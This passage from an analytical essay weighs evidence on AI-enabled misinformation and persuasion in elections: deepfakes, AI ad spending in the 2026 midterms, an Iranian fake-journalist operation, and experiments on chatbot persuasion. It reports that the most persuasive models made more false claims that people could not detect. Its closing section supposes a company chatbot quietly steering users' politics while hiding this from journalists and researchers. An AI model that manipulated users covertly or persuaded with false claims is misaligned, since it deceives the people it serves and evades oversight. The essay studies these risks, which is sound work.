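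Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more damage per view, but they received only 8.7 million views, or 0.3 percent of the total. The researchers estimated that these stories lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points per American Facebook user. Unflagged sceptical stories lowered it by an estimated 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. Many came from mainstream outlets, and the most viewed was a *Chicago Tribune* report that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a vaccination and that officials were investigating the cause. Nearly 55 million people saw it, more than six times the views of all the flagged stories combined.

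Both sides can use this result. Sceptics can point out that outright fabrication, which people most fear from AI, had almost no effect because hardly anyone saw it. Critics can answer that misleading content did persuade people on a large scale, and that anyone who counts only fabricated stories misses nearly all the damage. Open vigilance gives little protection against the *Tribune* story, which was plausible, accurate and from a newspaper readers had reason to trust.

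The 2.28-point estimate is an extrapolation, however. The researchers paid participants to read material they might otherwise have scrolled past, and measured their intentions shortly afterwards. The comparison between flagged and unflagged stories is more reliable than either estimate alone, because the same method produced both. It suggests that new AI-fabricated articles matter less than whether outlets with large audiences start using AI to find alarming angles on true events.

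Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues make the broader case against the sceptics in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think* (2024). They argue that narrow definitions make the problem look small, and point to the false claim that Joe Biden stole the 2020 election, which helped bring a mob to the Capitol in January 2021. They also argue that a shortage of experiments is not evidence that misinformation is harmless, because researchers cannot expose half a country to an election lie and use the other half as a control group.

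The sceptics' best reply is that Donald Trump and his allies spread that claim, through speeches and television as much as through websites, to supporters who were ready to believe them. Simon and Altay also regard politicians' attacks on democracy as a grave danger, so the two camps disagree less about the harm than about what to call it. The election lie spread without AI, which supports the view that technology is secondary. But it also counts against the idea that political falsehoods are mostly harmless because few people act on them.

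### Elections from 2023 to 2025

Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake audio recording circulated in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to talk with a journalist about rigging the vote. His party lost, and foreign commentators suggested that the deepfake had swung the election. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik examined the case and found no good evidence that it had. They noted that trust in institutions was already low and that some politicians were themselves spreading pro-Russian falsehoods.

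Counts of AI misinformation in the 2024 elections were low. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election. Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 election deepfakes from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that the makers of the deceptive ones could have produced similar material cheaply without AI.

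Such counts are weak evidence of safety when platforms decide what outsiders can see. Meta's percentage covers only what fact-checkers had time to rate. In August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which many researchers used to follow posts on Facebook, and X had already begun to charge high prices for its data. Private messages are even harder to study. A sceptic can fairly reply that household panels don't depend on the platforms' cooperation, and that a fake seen by enough people to swing a national vote would be hard to hide from journalists looking for one. That is a good argument against very large effects, but a count of viral cases would not reveal a shift of two percentage points, like the one Father Coughlin seems to have caused in 1936.

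### The American midterms of 2026

The low numbers of 2024 may also reflect restraint by campaigns. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, cites a November 2025 study which found that campaigns were wary of generative AI because they expected the press and the public to react badly. By 2026 many campaigns were no longer so wary.

Several of the spending figures in the press come from the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising. In its first count, published in May, the group found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, 20 of which had first appeared since the beginning of April (Wesleyan Media Project, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*). By 4 September it had found at least 164, on which sponsors had spent just under $80 million (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). In October it counted 220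 ads and at least $137 million in spending (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026).

After the election, Deck (2026) reported a higher total in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* and said that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Deck credits the journalism institute Poynter and names no tracker, so the $187 million may not be directly comparable with Wesleyan's figures.

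Wesleyan's researchers found the ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for AI visuals. They call their count an undercount because the federal government and many states don't require labels. In May, 48 percent of the ads they had found carried a disclaimer. A later report, cited in Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026), found no disclaimer on more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos. Part of the growth since May may come from closer attention by journalists. The totals also include ads that AI only enhanced and ads that deceive nobody. Spending on all political ads had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026). AI ads would then make up somewhat under 3 percent of that spending.

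Who spent the money matters more than how much they spent, because campaigns and their allies pay to reach voters. When they use AI, voters' limited attention no longer keeps them from seeing the result, so sceptics have to argue that people resist being persuaded by what they see.

The Senate race in Texas was the most prominent test. Sponsors spent more than $112 million on ads there between 8 and 27 September, with 82.5 percent of it coming from outside groups, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). The Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, released a realistic ad in which an AI-made copy of the Democrat, James Talarico, delivered some of his most controversial remarks about sex, God and Christianity. Talarico had made such remarks, but the ad changed some of the wording and removed context, according to Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this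 election* (2026). PolitiFact checked other clips that used fake footage to show Talarico reading out real posts from his X account. In June the state's governor, Greg Abbott, posted an image of what seemed to be a female version of Talarico, which Google's AI tool Gemini identified as made mostly or wholly with Google's AI.

This material is closer to an old-fashioned attack ad than to the invented scandal that people feared in 2023. A campaign could have shown the same quotations on a black screen. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker that Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotes without AI, because so many voters dislike it. But a viewer who watches a lifelike Talarico speak cannot tell which words he actually used. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor added that viewers may keep the bad feeling such a clip creates even if they know it is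 synthetic.

Talarico won, despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) describes him that way and quotes Republican strategists who said that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. His win makes it hard to believe that deepfakes are decisive, but it doesn't show that they had no effect. Republicans sponsored most of the AI ads and suffered heavy losses across the country, so a simple comparison would suggest that the ads lost them votes, just as a simple comparison suggested that Hitler's speeches lost him votes. Without the ads, Paxton might have lost by more or by less. To find out, researchers would need the kind of matched comparison that Selb and Munzert made. Even that would measure only the effect of advertising, and not of the chatbots that some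 campaigns used to talk with voters.

### False reporters in real outlets

Simon and Altay expect trusted news organisations to act as a filter when fakes become common. In October 2026 OpenAI described an operation that got past some smaller outlets. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that users in Iran invented seven journalists, supposedly from the United States and other Western countries. About a dozen small to medium outlets published almost 100 articles under these names between July 2025 and October 2026, more often after war broke out between the United States and Iran.

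The operators used ChatGPT to check and revise the articles and to write the cover letters to editors, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), so it is safer to call the articles AI-assisted than AI-written. Some outlets, including one with almost two million Facebook followers, shared the articles on their own social media pages. The operators also posted comments on social media under the false names. The comments got a few likes each, many from the operation's own accounts. On OpenAI's six-step scale of reach, the articles scored 4 and the comments 2. OpenAI could not say who was behind the campaign, but thought it resembled the work of firms paid to run influence campaigns.

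The contrast between the articles and the comments supports much of the sceptics' theory. Text from unknown accounts failed to find an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) also reported no sign of a meaningful audience for an earlier Iranian campaign that year. The operators did better once they used the reputation of real publications, but that success weakens the claim that trust in sources will protect people. A small outlet with few editors is a weak filter, and AI removes the clumsy English that might have made an editor suspicious. The reviewer at Traditions of Conflict had this kind of deception in mind.

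The harm is easy to overstate. The score of 4 measures how far the articles spread, but neither it nor a page's two million followers shows how many people read them, let alone believed them. The operators may not have needed AI. OpenAI had closed all their accounts by August, but the last article came out in October, so either an editor was slow to publish it or the operators produced it without ChatGPT. A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time relied mainly on people. Local staff at its fake think-tank in Latin America produced most of its original content, apparently without knowing whom they worked for.

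### Evidence on the liar's dividend

Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Walker that the main danger of AI-made media is that dishonest people will dismiss real evidence as fake. Politicians have tried this, though that doesn't show that it works. In August 2024, for example, Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at an airport near Detroit, although thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it.

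Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling true stories misinformation in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants learned of real scandals involving politicians and then saw different responses the politician might have given. When participants had read about the scandal, a false claim of misinformation won back some support, more than an apology or silence did. It worked across party lines, which counts against the view of Simon, Altay and Mercier that such denials depend mostly on partisanship. The denial largely failed when participants had seen the scandal on video. The denials also did not reduce general trust in the media, although the more pessimistic predictions imply that they would.

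Denials failed against video, but this is reassuring only while people think video is hard to fake, and the researchers collected their data before convincing AI video became common. In earlier experiments, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warning people about deepfakes did not help them recognise manipulated political videos but made them more likely to dismiss real ones. Sceptics can cite this as evidence that alarm about deepfakes is itself harmful. It also means that politicians caught on camera may have found it easier since 2024 to claim the footage is fake, whether voters learned to doubt video from the warnings or from the ads.

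## What experiments on persuasion show

Experiments can test whether AI ads and viral fakes change people's minds, which can't be learned by counting them. Researchers choose at random who receives a message, so a clear difference in opinion afterwards is probably due to the message. In 2023 such experiments mostly supported the view that fears of AI misinformation are overblown. Newer ones, in which people converse with a chatbot, are harder to reconcile with it.

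### Calls, visits and advertisements

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments on American campaigns with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on how people vote in a general election was zero. Campaigns that contacted voters months before the election persuaded some of them, but the effect faded. Campaigns also persuaded voters in the rare cases where a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign spent heavily on finding persuadable voters.

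In 2023 Minali Aggarwal and colleagues reported an experiment with 2 million voters in five battleground states. Before the 2020 election, an $8.9 million programme showed randomly chosen voters eight months of social media ads against Donald Trump. Turnout did not change on average, but it rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. Public records show who voted but not for whom, so the trial is only indirect evidence about persuasion. It does suggest that even a large digital campaign has little effect.

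Most of this contact was brief, and much of it was one-way. Broockman and Kalla had also found in 2016 that a single doorstep conversation of about ten minutes could reduce prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. A long conversation was therefore always the most likely exception to the rule that campaigns persuade hardly anyone, and Mercier himself expected this.

### Conversations with chatbots

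In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and collected 76,977 responses. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. The average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points.

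GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message it had written. A month after people talked with another model, GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the persuasive effect remained.

The 2023 prediction that tailoring would add little has held up well. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about the participant, such as earlier opinions, age and party, and this added only 0.43 points on average. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, uses the result against what he calls the myth of microtargeting, which spread after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica was said to have swung votes in 2016. But even a chatbot that knows nothing about a user in advance can respond to whatever the user types. The experiment shows that having information about each voter beforehand adds little, perhaps because voters will explain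 their doubts if asked.

The prediction that effects would be small because people are hard to persuade looks weaker, though this depends on the subject. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), chatbots argued for a leading candidate in American, Canadian and Polish elections. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, a candidate's opponents moved about 10 points. Simon maintains that deeply held political views are very hard to change, which fits the American results better than the Canadian and Polish ones.

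*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with human persuaders who could win cash prizes. The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and had about eight paid hours to prepare.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
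| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They improved a little, but not by enough to rule out chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. AI's advantage might therefore be smaller in spoken conversation, where nobody can deliver 300 words at once.

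In a further experiment, participants talked with an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. This is good evidence that AI can change behaviour as well as survey answers, although giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than changing one's vote.

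Most of these effects did not last. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The fundraising chats had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Simon could fairly say that durable persuasion is still hard, but the 1.9 points remaining from one chat with the AI is more than the zero one would expect from Kalla and Broockman's review.

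Newer models also seem to be more persuasive than political advertisements. In 2025, Kalla and other colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) repeated the comparison with later models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Chatbots raised the share of participants who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for an advertisement. These figures are changes in the share of people on one side of a question, so they are not comparable with movements along a 0 to 100 scale.

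### True facts and false ones

The 2025 British study tested eight ways of arguing. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. In the 2026 contest with debaters, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect between groups of human and AI persuaders. The AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down.

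Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that the same instruction to use information made no overall difference. It made Anthropic's Claude models more persuasive and OpenAI's GPT models less so. Conversations with more sources and numbers did not shift opinion more, but those that suggested a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, did. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so participants who were already changing their minds may have prompted the suggestions. Still, it is too early to conclude that the volume of facts fully explains how persuasive a model is.

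If people are persuaded mostly by facts, that fits open vigilance, which allows good arguments to change minds. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

Many of the reasons were false, and participants could not tell. In the 2025 study, 81 percent of the AI's claims were accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the versions built to be as persuasive as possible, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things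 up. False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

Open vigilance can explain this failure. Few people know enough about public policy to spot a wrong statistic. They could rely on their trust in the source instead, but participants in the 2026 experiment did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A friend who keeps inventing figures risks being caught and losing trust, and Mercier's evolutionary argument relies on penalties of that kind. A stranger in a single online chat faces nothing similar. People who respond sensibly to evidence will also respond to false evidence they cannot check, so they can be deceived even if Mercier is right about how they reason.

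It is less clear that false claims make a chatbot more persuasive. In one version of the 2025 experiment, the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, and this did not make it more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the whole study, false claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The most likely interpretation is that models pushed to produce many claims run out of accurate ones.

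Simon and Altay suggested that persuasion by facts should on average favour well-supported conclusions. That would follow if people could recognise bad facts, or if models could not produce enough of them to defend a bad conclusion, but neither seems safe to assume. Thomas Costello and colleagues have found that AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories and, in a 2026 paper, that it can also talk people into them.

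### Who will have the conversation?

Simon accepts that AI models have become very good at persuasion. His main reply to these studies is that this skill may be harder to turn into influence outside the laboratory, where people may not give chatbots their attention. The British researchers paid participants to talk with a chatbot, a design known as forced exposure, and others might not do so unpaid. People may also learn to discount chatbots they distrust, as they already do with politicians and newspapers. Both Hackenburg studies make much the same point about attention, and Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also concludes that AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals outside the laboratory.

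A simple illustration shows how much this matters. Suppose that a campaign's chatbot moves everyone who talks with it by 12 points, but only 1 percent of voters do so. The average effect across the electorate is

0.01 × 12 = 0.12 points.

If the effect then shrinks to 1.9 points, as it did in the 2026 follow-up, the average falls to about 0.02.

The 1 percent figure is invented for illustration, but the available evidence suggests a similar rate. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues bought ads on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ads, 73 wrote at least two messages, which is just under 1 percent. Vector Political, a company that sends AI texts for campaigns, told NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* in July 2026 that it had sent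 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is also about 1 percent, even though the company has every reason to make its product sound popular.

Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost of persuading one voter: $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with YouTube advertisements. This seems to favour chatbots, but it depends on treating the two differently. The cost of persuading a voter with an advertisement is

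cost per view ÷ (effect in the survey × share of that effect that survives outside it).

The researchers put the cost of one view of the advertisement at 5 cents and the longer-term effect in the survey at 5 percentage points. They assumed that only 1 percent of the advertisement's effect would survive outside the survey, while the chatbot would keep all of its effect. The 1 percent was the lowest guess from 12 experts they consulted. Using the median guess of 14 percent reduces the cost of persuading a voter by advertisement to about $7, far below the chatbot's. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated what a chatbot could do outside a survey, so their estimate does not show that chatbots are cheaper.

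Public dislike could be another obstacle. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described possible campaign contacts to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. In both countries, people judged contact from an AI less acceptable than contact from a human campaigner, more threatening to their freedom to form opinions, and more damaging to their trust in the organisation behind it. They also expected it to do less good and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. But AI contact did not consistently make them less willing to take part. Dislike may not prevent persuasion either. When Chen and colleagues had a chatbot identify itself as an AI to some participants and as a human to others, it was equally persuasive.

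Campaigns have gone ahead with chatbots regardless. Convos, one of the companies selling the technology, sends mass texts to start conversations that a chatbot can continue, according to Deseret News (2026). It worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and told NPR that it was aiming for more than 100 in 2026; about half that many had signed up by July. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in October that campaigns were using such texts to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that a chatbot may give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. Nobody has yet published a randomised test of how these conversations affected votes in the midterms, and for now the vendors' figures show little beyond how many people replied.

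### Persuasion that is cheap or hidden

AI may be dangerous because it is cheap, even if it persuades no better than people do. Each conversation cost Chen and colleagues about 5 cents in computing, while the British researchers paid professional canvassers £140 an hour. Few campaigns ever had enough volunteers to answer every voter's questions, and a foreign government that wanted to argue with thousands of strangers had to hire and train people who spoke the language. AI largely removes these limits. The sceptics are right that cheaper conversations don't make anyone listen, so the effect should be greatest where people have already started talking, as in comment threads or replies to a campaign's texts. It may also be greater in contests where voters know little and can't rely on party labels, such as ballot measures.

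Company rules offer limited protection here. Hackenburg and colleagues took Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, and had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 replies at each turn. This raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. Simon and Altay's argument that AI companies will keep political actors away from their users is sound, but it doesn't cover campaigns that run their own model and contact voters from a list of phone numbers.

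AI companies already have the audience that campaigns lack, since hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week. If one of these chatbots quietly steered its users, nobody would have to invite them to a political conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues warned in 2026 that AI companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. They left open whether repeated conversations would sustain or add to the effect of a single one.

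Covert steering might have less effect on each person than open argument, since the chatbots in the experiments spent a whole conversation on one subject. But it could have a larger total effect if it reached more people. If 40 percent of voters used a chatbot that moved each of them by 1 point, the average shift across all voters would be 0.4 points, more than three times the 0.12 in the earlier illustration. Both the 40 percent and the 1 point are assumptions. A company that tried covert steering would have to hide it from journalists and researchers, who can ask the chatbot the same questions.

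Simon worries more about AI's effect on trust than its effect on votes. He thinks careless use of AI by governments, parties and news organisations could harm democracy more than AI built to sway elections, because people already expect AI to make these institutions worse. The survey by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch gives this some support. Merely reading about a campaign that used AI to contact voters lowered people's opinion of the organisation responsible.
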